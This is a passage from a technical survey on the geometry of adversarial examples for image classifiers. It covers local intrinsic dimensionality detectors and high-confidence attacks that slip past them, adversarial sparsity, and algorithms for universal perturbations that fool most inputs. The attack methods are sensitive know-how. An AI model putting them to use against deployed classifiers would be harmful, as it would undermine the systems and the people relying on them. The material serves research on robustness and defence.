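of the distance between them. The theorem holds for fractions below one half and for large enough datasets. With $k = 100$, the fraction is 41% at an LID of 20 and 10% at an LID of 100.

Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of k-NN classifiers*, gives a shorter argument for a slightly different attack, which moves a stored example towards the query. Close to the query, the number of stored examples within distance $r$ grows like $r^{\mathrm{LID}}$. If the $k_t$-th and $k_x$-th nearest examples are at distances $t$ and $x$, with $t < x$, then $k_t/k_x \approx (t/x)^{\mathrm{LID}}$. To reach rank $k_t$, the farther example must move a fraction $1 - t/x$ of its distance to the query, or about $1 - (k_t/k_x)^{1/\mathrm{LID}}$. Moving the hundredth-nearest example into the top ten takes 37% of its distance at an LID of 5 and 4.5% at an LID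 of 50.

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on artificial datasets of up to a billion points and on a billion real image descriptors. Of 10,000 queries on the real descriptors, only 22 needed a larger move than the theorem's limit. The necessary move also shrank as LID rose on deep-network features of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, though more slowly than the formula predicts.

The theorem is about the LID of the clean input, with the perturbation measured relative to the distance to another example. A perturbation that goes a tenth of the way to a photograph of something else may still be visible. Amsaleg and colleagues only conjectured that the trend extends to deep networks. Their follow-up, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), covers moves away from a target as well as towards it, but it is also about neighbour rankings.

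Other theories start from the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and found that attacks became easier as the resolution rose. They also found that the share of pixel space each class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. Several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions assume that classes are spread out much more evenly, so these proofs don't explain the trend for real images.

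### The measurements on adversarial inputs

Ma and colleagues predicted instead that an adversarial input has a higher LID than the clean input it came from. They reasoned that normal images lie near a sheet of fairly low dimension, while an attack can change every pixel and so pushes the image off the sheet. They tested this with five kinds of attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). As a control, they added random noise of the same size as each perturbation.

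They estimated LID at each layer of the network, using distances between the layer's outputs for different images. The neighbours came from random batches of 100 normal images, and $k$ was 20 or 30. At the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, adversarial images had clearly higher LIDs than normal or noisy ones. This difference appeared only in the last few layers, and LID hardly separated the groups in the pixels or the convolutional layers.

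A simple detector trained on the LIDs from all layers did well, as measured by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random non-adversarial one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The detector's AUC was between 97.6% and 99.2% on the three datasets against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, the strongest of the five. The lowest AUC in any test was 82.4%, for one-step gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

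These estimates are only partly local. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images has about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours usually come from at least two classes. The neighbours are also normal images, and the estimate does not measure whether the model misclassifies points near the adversarial image.

A high LID may mean only that a point is away from the data. If the input with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 is moved 3 units straight off the sheet that contains them, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5. The estimate rises from 1.7 to 4.2, although the data have gained no dimensions and no classifier is involved. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses LID in much this way, as one of four interchangeable scores for how far an input's internal representation is from clean ones. It uses these scores to detect attacks on models that match images with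 text.

LID also contains no information about shared directions, because it depends only on the distances to neighbours, not on where they lie. In pixel space it doesn't depend on the classifier either, so if classifiers A and B from the earlier example had the same inputs, every LID would be the same for both.

### Adversarial inputs that pass as normal

Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the optimisation attack. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace this failure to the search method. The penalty's gradient moves the image towards or away from its current neighbours, but those neighbours change as it moves, so following the gradient doesn't reliably lower the LID.

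An attack that was not designed to lower LID still got past the detector. It was an ordinary attack on the network, continued until the wrong class led by a wide margin (a high-confidence attack). With an l-infinity budget of 0.015, it cut the network's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

Adding high-confidence examples to the detector's training did not solve the problem. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained detectors on the same attack and confidence level that they would face. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for the Carlini and Wagner attack still fell from 89% at the lowest confidence to 40% at the highest, and the AUC fell from 99% to 83%. Training on a mixture of confidence levels brought the detection rate below 45%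 even for low-confidence attacks.

Lu and colleagues also tested adversarial images computed for one network on another. Some of the very low detection rates in this test are misleading. The detector caught only 1% of the weakest transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, but few of those attacks worked, since the second network still classified 96% of the images correctly. The high-confidence attacks on MNIST are a fairer test. One of them left 1.8% of digits correctly classified, and the detector caught 31%.

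These results refute the claim that a high LID marks adversarial inputs in general. The evidence favours the possibility, raised by Athalye and colleagues, that it is a by-product of certain attacks. Stopping between two classes can't be the whole reason low-confidence images stand out, because Ma and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 against an attack that always takes 50 steps and goes well past the boundary.

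The detector's failures don't undermine the broader geometric claim that an input has many adversarial directions around it. Those failures concern distances to normal images, whereas the evidence for many directions comes from locating the decision boundary. The theorem about nearest-neighbour classifiers also still holds, because it concerns clean inputs.

Whether LID separates the two groups depends on what the distances are between. For text prompts that attack language models, *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that LIDs of single words barely differ between harmful and harmless prompts, while LIDs of whole prompts average 19.5 and 3.5. (The dimension of the whole region that a network assigns to a class, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures, is a different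 quantity.)

### How far an attacker has to look

Robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if even one allowed perturbation succeeds, so a defence that removed 99% of the successful perturbations around every input would still score zero. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, therefore measure how hard it is to find a successful perturbation when the attacker can search only part of the allowed set. They call this measure adversarial sparsity, and it is higher when successful perturbations are harder to find.

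For an l2 budget, the attacker can use only full-length perturbations within an angle $\alpha$ of a random direction. A binary search finds the smallest $\alpha$ at which projected gradient descent succeeds. Sparsity is the average of this angle, in radians, over 100 random directions. For an l-infinity budget, the procedure starts from a random pattern that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. It then counts how many values, taken in random order, the attacker must be free to reverse to succeed.

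A flat boundary again makes a useful comparison. If it is at distance $D$ and the budget is $\varepsilon$, the successful perturbations are those within an angle of $\arccos(D/\varepsilon)$ of the normal. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the normal, so the attacker needs an angle of about

$$90^\circ - \arccos(D/\varepsilon) = \arcsin(D/\varepsilon).$$

For classifiers A and B, this angle is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians. Sparsity is the same for both. When the boundary is flat, neither sparsity nor the count of orthogonal directions gives any information beyond the distance to the boundary.

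Olivier and Raj found the following values on CIFAR-10 for an undefended network and three kinds of adversarially trained network. The l2 budget is 0.5 and the l-infinity budget is 0.03.

| Network | Robust accuracy, l2 | Sparsity, l2 (radians) | Robust accuracy, l-infinity | Sparsity, l-infinity (pixel values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.2% | 277 |
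| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.8% | 202 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with extra data | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.9% | 213 |

On the undefended network, an attacker who starts from a random direction has to turn only about 10 degrees. A flat boundary would give this angle at a distance of about 0.09. This distance agrees well with Paiton and colleagues' measurements on another undefended network, where a budget of 0.1 was enough to fool the network on almost half of the images. Even with a flat boundary this close, fewer than one random perturbation in $10^{22}$ would succeed.

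Adversarial training greatly increases sparsity, but among adversarially trained networks, sparsity doesn't rise steadily with robust accuracy. Under the l-infinity budget, the network in this group with the highest robust accuracy has the lowest sparsity. Olivier and Raj conclude that higher robust accuracy doesn't necessarily mean far fewer adversarial perturbations, and that many improvements remove the last few perturbations around inputs that were already almost robust.

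Their averages cover only the inputs that are still vulnerable, so an average can fall even when no input becomes easier to attack. Suppose three inputs have sparsities of 100, 200 and 300, and better training makes the third fully robust without changing the others. The average then falls from 200 to 150. Olivier and Raj think this selection effect probably explains the falling averages, and it fits their conclusion. But the averages don't show that the better networks have more adversarial perturbations around any given input. That would require measuring the same inputs on both networks.

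Sparsity is more useful where robust accuracy is zero throughout. Compressing images as JPEGs before classification doesn't stop a strong attack, but it raises l-infinity sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9. Under the l2 budget, it gives no improvement. Sparsity also varies widely between images, averaging 0.180 for the undefended network with a standard deviation of 0.144.

Olivier and Raj relate sparsity to the share of perturbations that succeed by assuming that the successful ones are spread evenly over the allowed set. They note that this relation fails when successful perturbations are concentrated on one side. They also suggest that sparsity estimates the number of adversarial regions and LID estimates their size. The claim about LID is doubtful, because the LID estimate is computed from distances to normal images, without probing the adversarial region.

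### Between random noise and the attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, starts from a perturbation that an attack has already found and asks how much of it can be replaced by noise. Let $v$ be the attack's direction, scaled to length 1, and $D$ the number of pixel values. Rossolini draws random vectors

$$\xi = \kappa v + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $z$ is noise with variance 1 in each pixel value, and rescales each vector to the size of the original perturbation. The score is the share of these vectors that fool the network. At $\kappa = 0$ they are pure noise, and as $\kappa$ grows they approach the attack itself.

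The noise $z$ has length about $\sqrt{D}$, so the cosine of the angle between $\xi$ and $v$ is about $\kappa/\sqrt{D+\kappa^2}$. Rossolini uses $\kappa^* = D^{1/4}$ as a reference value, at which $\xi$ is still close to random noise. For the ImageNet photographs, $\kappa^*$ is about 20, so a typical $\xi$ is 87 degrees from the attack.

The results below are for a ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with an l2 budget of 1. Rossolini's "noise-aware attack" averages the gradient over noisy versions of the current perturbation at each step.

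| Attack | Success of the attack itself | Share fooled at $\kappa^*$ | $\kappa$ needed to fool 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 99.9% | 5.3% | 68 |
| One gradient step | 80.1% | 11.7% | 39 |
| Noise-aware attack | 95.7% | 12.8% | 31 |

Projected gradient descent with 20 steps is the strongest attack in the usual sense, but it performs worst once noise dominates. Across four networks and two l2 budgets, its success rate at the reference value was between 3.0% and 8.2%. Under l-infinity budgets the range was 0.9% to 3.6%, but this comparison is less fair because rescaling noise until its largest pixel change reaches the budget leaves most pixels barely changed. The noise then has less than a quarter of the l2 length of a perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel.

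Rossolini concludes that projected gradient descent exploits extremely narrow ranges of directions, and that its success poorly predicts how a network handles random noise. The second conclusion is well supported. In a separate test, even 700,000 random perturbations per image fooled the networks far less often than attacks did, except at large budgets.

A low score at $\kappa^*$ doesn't imply a narrow adversarial region, however. Around an input of classifier A, everything beyond a flat sheet is adversarial, so the region is very broad. Yet with $v$ along the normal and 100 dimensions, $\kappa^*$ is 3.2 and only about 1% of the vectors reach the boundary. At $\kappa = 10$ nearly all of them do. For a flat boundary, then, the score mainly reflects the distance to the boundary, and an average over many images mostly depends on how many are very close to it. This is consistent with Rossolini's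 finding that, at low $\kappa$, the images with high scores were mostly ones that the network had labelled with low confidence.

Comparing attacks on the same images avoids this problem because the boundary is the same. The lower score of projected gradient descent must then come from the direction of its perturbations. Its many steps keep raising the loss after the label has changed, which may turn the perturbation away from the normal of the nearest boundary.

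The score is the same for classifiers A and B when each attack follows the input's own normal, so it gives no evidence about shared directions. Rossolini tested each direction only on the photograph it came from, but testing it on other photographs could provide such evidence. If noise centred on the direction found for one photograph also fooled the network on others, at values of $\kappa$ where noise centred on a random direction did not, the photographs would share that direction.

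## The dataset-wide view: one perturbation that fools most inputs

Every measure so far describes one input at a time, so none can distinguish classifier A from classifier B, but searching for a single perturbation that fools the classifier on most inputs can. If such a perturbation also works on images not used in the search, it must exploit something that holds across the dataset. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such perturbations for six ImageNet classifiers in 2016. Their results are the main evidence that adversarial vulnerability is a property of a classifier and its dataset as a whole.

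### Building the perturbation one image at a time

The algorithm needs a set of images $X$, a budget $\xi$ and a target fooling rate. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label the perturbation changes, whether or not that label was right. The perturbation $v$ starts at zero. For each image $x_i$ in turn, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the network on $x_i + v$. If $v$ already changes the label, go on to the next image.
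2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that gives the perturbed image a new label:
$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i + v + r) \neq f(x_i).$$
3. Add this change to $v$ and move the result back inside the budget: $v \leftarrow P_\xi(v + \Delta v_i)$.

For an l2 budget, $P_\xi$ shrinks $v$ to length $\xi$ if it is longer than that. For an l-infinity budget, it cuts any pixel change larger than $\xi$ back to $\xi$. After each pass through the images, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on $X$ and stops once the rate reaches the target.

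The search in step 2 starts from $x_i + v$, not $x_i$, so an image that $v$ almost fools adds very little to $v$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adding up the smallest perturbations of all the images and scaling the sum to the same length works much worse. Moving $v$ back inside the budget can undo its success on earlier images, so the algorithm makes several passes. It looks for a universal perturbation that fits the budget, not the smallest one.

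### Success on images outside the search

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they used an l2 budget of 2,000 and an l-infinity budget of 10. Each budget is about 4% of the average image's corresponding norm, and the perturbations are hard to see.

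| Network | l2, images used | l2, unseen images | l-infinity, images used | l-infinity, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The perturbations work almost as well on unseen images as on the images used to compute them. The largest drop is 2.4 percentage points.

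A classifier like B could not produce these figures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation would need an l2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. For a flat boundary, this norm is the distance to the boundary multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 388 for these images. The distance is therefore about 50, and a vector of length 2,000 reaches the boundary if its cosine with the boundary normal is at least 0.025. If the normals of 10,000 images were random and unrelated, the squared cosines between any one vector and those normals would add up to at most about 1.6, so no vector could fool the network on more than about 2,500 of the images. A vector chosen using these images would do no better than a random one on unseen images, because the normals of the first 10,000 would contain no information about the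 rest.

Several almost orthogonal perturbations can each fool the same network on most images. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and ran the algorithm five times on GoogLeNet, no two of the resulting perturbations had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

### How many images the search needs

A perturbation computed from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no image among those 500.

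The number of images needed depends heavily on the search method. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed $v$ directly to raise the network's average loss over the images. Before each update, they adjusted the network's parameters and the images slightly to lower the loss, so that $v$ had to succeed under harder conditions. They also reran the 2016 algorithm with the same l-infinity budget of 10. The table gives fooling rates on the validation set.

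| Network | 2016 algorithm, 10,000 images | 2016 algorithm, 500 images | 2025 method, 10,000 images | 2025 method, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84.3% | 48.7% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 55.0% | 15.9% | 93.3% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 75.4% | 26.7% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| VGG-19 | 74.8% | 26.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.4% | 18.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

In this rerun, the 2016 algorithm did much worse than in the original experiments, where it reached 78.9% on GoogLeNet and 84.0% on ResNet-152. Both sets of figures underestimate the networks' vulnerability, since the newer method fools every network on more than 92% of images within the same budget. With 500 images, the gap between the methods is largest on GoogLeNet, at 72 percentage points. A low fooling rate from a small sample may therefore result from a poor search rather than a lack of shared directions.

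The images used to compute the perturbation need not come from the training dataset. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists a method that reached fooling rates between 88.9% and 96.2% on the same five networks with ImageNet images, and between 76.8% and 92.2% with images from COCO, a different collection of photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports 96.7% on AlexNet for a method that uses no training data.

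### The spectrum of boundary normals

To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the directions of the boundary normals. They computed the matrix $N$ described earlier, with one column for each validation image, for CaffeNet. Its singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly, so the normals are concentrated in fewer directions than random vectors are.

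To test whether the shared directions work as attacks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that had not contributed to $N$. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole pixel space fooled it on about 10%, and the algorithm's perturbation fooled it on 85%.

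The gap between 10% and 38% is evidence for a shared adversarial subspace. The span has only 100 of about 150,000 dimensions, and its axes came from other images, yet a random vector from it fools almost four times as many images as a random vector from the full space. The size of the gap also makes sense geometrically. In the full space, a random vector of length 2,000 typically advances only about 5 units along any given normal, a tenth of the typical distance to the boundary, so the 10% are probably images that were already very close to the boundary. Within the span, a random vector of the same length is spread over only 100 dimensions, so it typically advances 200 units along a normal that lies in the span.

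Half of these advances have the wrong sign, though, and lead away from the boundary. If a flat boundary's normal lay entirely in the span, a random vector from the span would succeed about 40% of the time at distance 50 and about 25% of the time at distance 135, roughly CaffeNet's average in the original DeepFool measurements. The measured 38% is within this range. The agreement is rough, because real normals lie only partly in the span and distances vary widely, but it suggests that wrong signs, rather than a lack of sharing, are the main limit on the success rate.

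The gap between 38% and 85% comes from choosing the vector deliberately. A random draw weights all 100 axes equally, although the first ones account for more of the normals than the last, and it picks their signs at random. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to their algorithm choosing a particular direction in the span. That is plausible, but they tested random vectors from the span and didn't measure how much of the optimised perturbation lies in it. In the simplest picture, each image has one flat boundary and the normals point both ways equally often. No vector could then fool the network on much more than half of the images, so this picture can't account for a rate of 85%.

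### Extracting a shared direction from three inputs

A small example shows how the algorithm and the singular vectors find a shared direction. Take three inputs in four dimensions, each at distance 1 from its own flat boundary, with unit normals

$$n_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0), \quad n_2 = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0), \quad n_3 = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6).$$

All three vectors point mostly along the first axis, and each also has a component of its own. A vector $v$ fools the classifier on input $i$ if $n_i^\top v \ge 1$.

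Suppose the l2 budget is 1.4. The algorithm starts with input 1 and sets $v = n_1$. For input 2, the dot product $n_2^\top v$ is already 0.64, so the algorithm adds only $0.36\,n_2$, which gives $v = (1.088, 0.6, 0.216, 0)$. For input 3, the dot product is 0.87, and adding $0.13\,n_3$ gives $v \approx (1.19, 0.60, 0.22, 0.08)$. This vector works on all three inputs after a single pass. Its length is 1.35, so the algorithm never has to shrink it. Its direction is closest to $n_1$ because input 1 came first, and a different order would have given a different vector.

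The singular vectors treat the inputs equally. The matrix with the three normals as columns has singular values 1.51, 0.6 and 0.6. The leading singular vector is the sum of the normals scaled to length 1:

$$u = (0.92,\ 0.23,\ 0.23,\ 0.23).$$

The shared parts of the normals add up in this sum, while the separate parts are spread over three axes. The cosine of $u$ with each normal is 0.87, so a vector of length 1/0.87 = 1.15 along $u$ fools all three inputs. This is the shortest universal perturbation in this example.

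If input 3 moves to the other side of its boundary, its normal becomes $-n_3$. The singular values stay the same, as they did for classifier A, and so does $u$. But a step of 1.15 along $u$ now fools only inputs 1 and 2 and moves input 3 further from its boundary. A step along $-u$ fools only input 3. A single vector can still fool all three, but it has to use the separate parts of the normals, and its length is at least 2.75.

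### Singular vectors from a few dozen images

If a few directions account for much of the vulnerability, a small sample should be enough to estimate them. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, did this with the procedure from the three-input example. They took the input-specific perturbations of 64 images and used their leading singular vector as a universal perturbation. They tried this with plain loss gradients, fast gradient sign perturbations and DeepFool.

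They also proved a guarantee. Let $\lambda$ be the average squared cosine between the leading singular vector and the attack directions, taken over the whole dataset, and let $\delta$ be any number between 0 and $\sqrt\lambda$. If a share $s$ of the images has a squared cosine below $\delta^2$, the average is at most $(1-s) + s\delta^2$. Since the average is $\lambda$, this gives

$$s \le \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\delta^2}.$$

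A step along the singular vector also works on all the other images where the input-specific attack works, if the step is $1/\delta$ times as long as the longest input-specific perturbation and the boundary is flat enough. In the three-input example, $\lambda$ is 0.76. With $\delta = 0.5$, a step of twice the distance to the boundary is guaranteed to work on at least 68% of the inputs, and it actually works on all three.

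Kamath and colleagues present the guarantee as a result about one fixed perturbation, but their proof allows its sign to differ between images. For a fixed vector with the better of the two signs, the guarantee covers only half as many images. It also requires $\lambda$ to be close to 1, and $\lambda$ can be far below 1 even when the spectrum falls quickly.

A second theorem bounds the number of images needed to estimate the singular vector. If the leading direction clearly stands out from the next, the bound grows with $1/\lambda$ and only logarithmically with the number of pixels. This fits the paper's finding that perturbations computed from 128 or 1,024 images were hardly better than those from 64.

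The singular-vector method nearly matched the 2016 algorithm only because both used the same 64 images. At an l2 norm of 32, the singular vectors fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 14% to 21% of images, while the algorithm's perturbations fooled them on 16% to 20%. The algorithm had reached 90.3% on VGG-16 when it used 10,000 images.

The two papers report norms on different scales. Kamath and colleagues give the average image norm as 450 for pixel values from 0 to 1, but an image of this size can have a norm of at most 388 in that range. They probably measured norms after the usual preprocessing for these networks, which subtracts a mean and divides by about 0.23. The 2016 budget of 2,000 would then be about 35 on their scale, and the closest norm they tested is 32. At this size, their singular vectors are not much better than the random perturbations that fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images.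 The experiment therefore supports the claim that input-specific attacks share a direction, but not that one singular vector from 64 images is a strong attack.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, got much more out of 64 images by attacking a hidden layer. Let $h(x)$ be the output of that layer and $J(x)$ its Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in $h$ for a small change in the input. For a small perturbation $v$,

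$$h(x+v) - h(x) \approx J(x)\,v .$$

They looked for the one $v$ that disturbs the layer most over all the images:

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_j \|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty = 10 .$$

The q-norm is the $q$-th root of the sum of the $q$-th powers of the absolute values, so a large $q$ puts most weight on the units that change most. With $q = 2$ and an l2 limit on $v$, the solution would be the leading singular vector of the vertically stacked Jacobians. For the l-infinity limit, they used a generalised singular vector with $q = 10$.

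The stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store for one layer of VGG-19, so they never built it. Starting from an initial vector, they repeated the update

$$v \leftarrow 10\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J^\top \psi(Jv)\big), \qquad \psi(y) = \mathrm{sign}(y)\,|y|^{q-1},$$

where $J$ is the stack and $\psi$ acts on each entry separately. Each update needs only products with $J$ and its transpose, which standard software can compute without storing the matrix.

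With the best layer for each network, the perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. The 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% when Khrulkov and Oseledets ran it with 128 images, and they estimate that it needs about 3,000 to reach 60%.

The method finds a pattern that strongly disturbs one layer, without using labels or searching for the decision boundary. That pattern changes the predicted label on about half of all images. Layers near the input generally gave the best results, and their patterns look like edges. This suggests that part of the shared vulnerability is in the early processing that every image goes through. But a larger disturbance doesn't reliably produce a higher fooling rate. On VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of another but a slightly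 lower fooling rate.

These rates don't hold for all newer networks. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, ran the same method with 256 images and tuned the layer and $q$ for each network. The fooling rate ranged from 13% on EfficientNet-B3 to 50% on ResNet-101, with 26% on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. But a low rate doesn't imply that a network is robust. On ResNet-152, this method reached 36%, whereas the 2025 method reached 84% with 500 images and the same budget. The transformer's low rate doesn't imply robustness either, although the evidence for a shared weakness is thinner there.

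### Incomplete success and larger perturbations

A universal perturbation can leave some images correctly classified even when the whole dataset shares a vulnerable direction. With classifier A, for example, inputs on opposite sides of the sheet have to move in opposite directions, so a single vector can fail on half of them. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes a universal direction, along which either $v$ or $-v$ works on each input, from a universal vector, whose sign is fixed.

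With many classes, an attack can avoid this problem by pushing every image towards the same label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed something close to this on GoogLeNet. They recorded which new label most images of each class received, and found that a few dominant labels took in images from many different classes. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space. An image that already has the dominant label can't be fooled by a push towards it, so some failures are to be expected. The failures have also become rare, since the 2025 method leaves fewer than 8% of labels unchanged on all five networks. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved that boundaries which curve the same way around many images allow small universal vectors.)

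The objection about size is stronger. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that universal perturbations are often larger than input-specific ones. On ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's input-specific perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's l2 norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. The universal budget of 4% is about 15 times the CaffeNet figure and 21 times the GoogLeNet figure.

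A universal attack can never do better than the best input-specific attacks within the same budget, because an attacker who may choose a separate perturbation for each image can also choose the same one every time. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) proves the corresponding inequality for the network's expected loss. The universal perturbation's extra length is therefore not evidence against shared directions. A random perturbation is a better comparison, and it would have to be about ten times as long as the universal one to fool the network on a typical image.

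But the extra length limits what we can learn from a universal perturbation about attacks on single images. If the boundary is flat, a vector 15 times as long as the distance to the boundary needs a cosine of only 1/15 with the normal, so it can fool the network while pointing 86 degrees away from the image's own smallest perturbation. By the lemma on orthogonal directions, 225 mutually orthogonal vectors of that length could each fool the network on the same image, which helps to explain why repeated runs of the algorithm produce such different perturbations. A high fooling rate at this budget requires most normals to share a small component, but the rest of each normal could still be specific to its image.

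## Why shared directions exist: flat and curved boundaries

A universal perturbation many times longer than the distance to the decision boundary needs only a small component along the boundary's normal near each image to cross it. In a 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation for flat boundaries. They argued that flat boundaries could not account for the fooling rates they had measured, and proved a second theorem for curved boundaries.

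### Flat boundaries with normals in a small subspace

The first theorem places every input at distance 1 from the boundary, so all lengths are multiples of that distance. Let $n(x)$ be the unit normal at the boundary point nearest to $x$, and let $S$ be a subspace of $m$ dimensions. Suppose that the projection of $n(x)$ onto $S$ has length at least $c$ for almost every input. Suppose also that the boundary near each input is flat, or no farther away than a flat one would be, out to the length

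$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\, c}, \qquad e \approx 2.718 .$$

Then $S$ contains a vector $v$ of length $\rho$ such that, for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the inputs, adding either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label.

The proof uses a random unit vector $v$ from $S$. Its dot product with $n(x)$ depends only on the part of $n(x)$ inside $S$, which has length at least $c$. A random unit vector in $m$ dimensions typically has a component of size about $1/\sqrt m$ along any fixed direction, and the chance that this size is below $\delta/\sqrt{em}$ is at most $\delta$. Multiplying this threshold by $\rho$ and $c$ gives 1, the distance to the boundary, so for each input, $v$ or $-v$ succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The average share of inputs on which $v$ or $-v$ succeeds is therefore at least $1-\delta$, so some $v$ must reach that share.

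If the normals lie entirely in a 100-dimensional subspace and the failure share is 20%, the formula gives a length of 82. This bound is loose, since a direct calculation with normally distributed components gives about 40. Without a shared subspace, $m$ would be the number of pixel values, about 150,000 for ImageNet, and the direct calculation would give about 1,500.

A linear classifier with $L$ classes always meets the condition on normals. Each normal is the difference between two of the classifier's $L$ weight vectors, so the normals lie in at most $L-1$ dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that in deep networks the normals span more dimensions than there are classes, and the bound becomes too large to explain the small perturbations they had found.

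The theorem also lets the sign vary between inputs. As with Kamath and colleagues' guarantee, this halves the share of inputs that a fixed vector is sure to fool, so the guaranteed fooling rate never exceeds 50%. The 2016 perturbations, however, fooled most networks on more than 80% of images.

Treating the boundary as flat is a good approximation in random directions. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, searched for the nearest boundary point within random $m$-dimensional subspaces of the $d$-dimensional input space. The projection of the boundary's unit normal onto such a subspace typically has length $\sqrt{m/d}$, so a flat boundary should be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far away there as in the full space. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with $m$ between $d/100$ and $d/4$, the average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times this prediction.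 But a universal perturbation is not a random direction, and the thesis also shows cross-sections in which the boundary curves sharply.

### Margins, smoothness and alignment

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) replaces the assumption that every input is at the same distance from a flat boundary with conditions that one can estimate from a network's scores and gradients. The paper considers a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of $f(x)$, and an attacker who starts from inputs with $f(x)>0$. The attacker may use a different perturbation for each input, but all perturbations must lie in a fixed subspace $V$.

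Three quantities determine how often this attacker succeeds. The first is the margin $m_f(x) = f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is the distance to the boundary if $f$ is linear. The second is the alignment of $V$ with the gradient, measured as the length of the projection of the unit gradient $\eta(x)$ onto $V$. The third is a bound $L$ on how quickly the gradient can change between points, so a small $L$ means a smooth function.

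Suppose the alignment at $x$ is at least $\alpha$. The best direction in $V$ is against the projected gradient, and a step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction leaves a score of at most

$$f(x) - \varepsilon\,\alpha\,\|\nabla f(x)\| + \tfrac12 L\varepsilon^2 .$$

The middle term is the gain from following the gradient, and the last is the most that a change in the gradient can take back. If the gradient has length at least $\beta$ and the budget is at most $\alpha\beta/L$, the last term is no more than half the middle one. The step then crosses the boundary whenever $m_f(x) \le \alpha\varepsilon/2$. This gives

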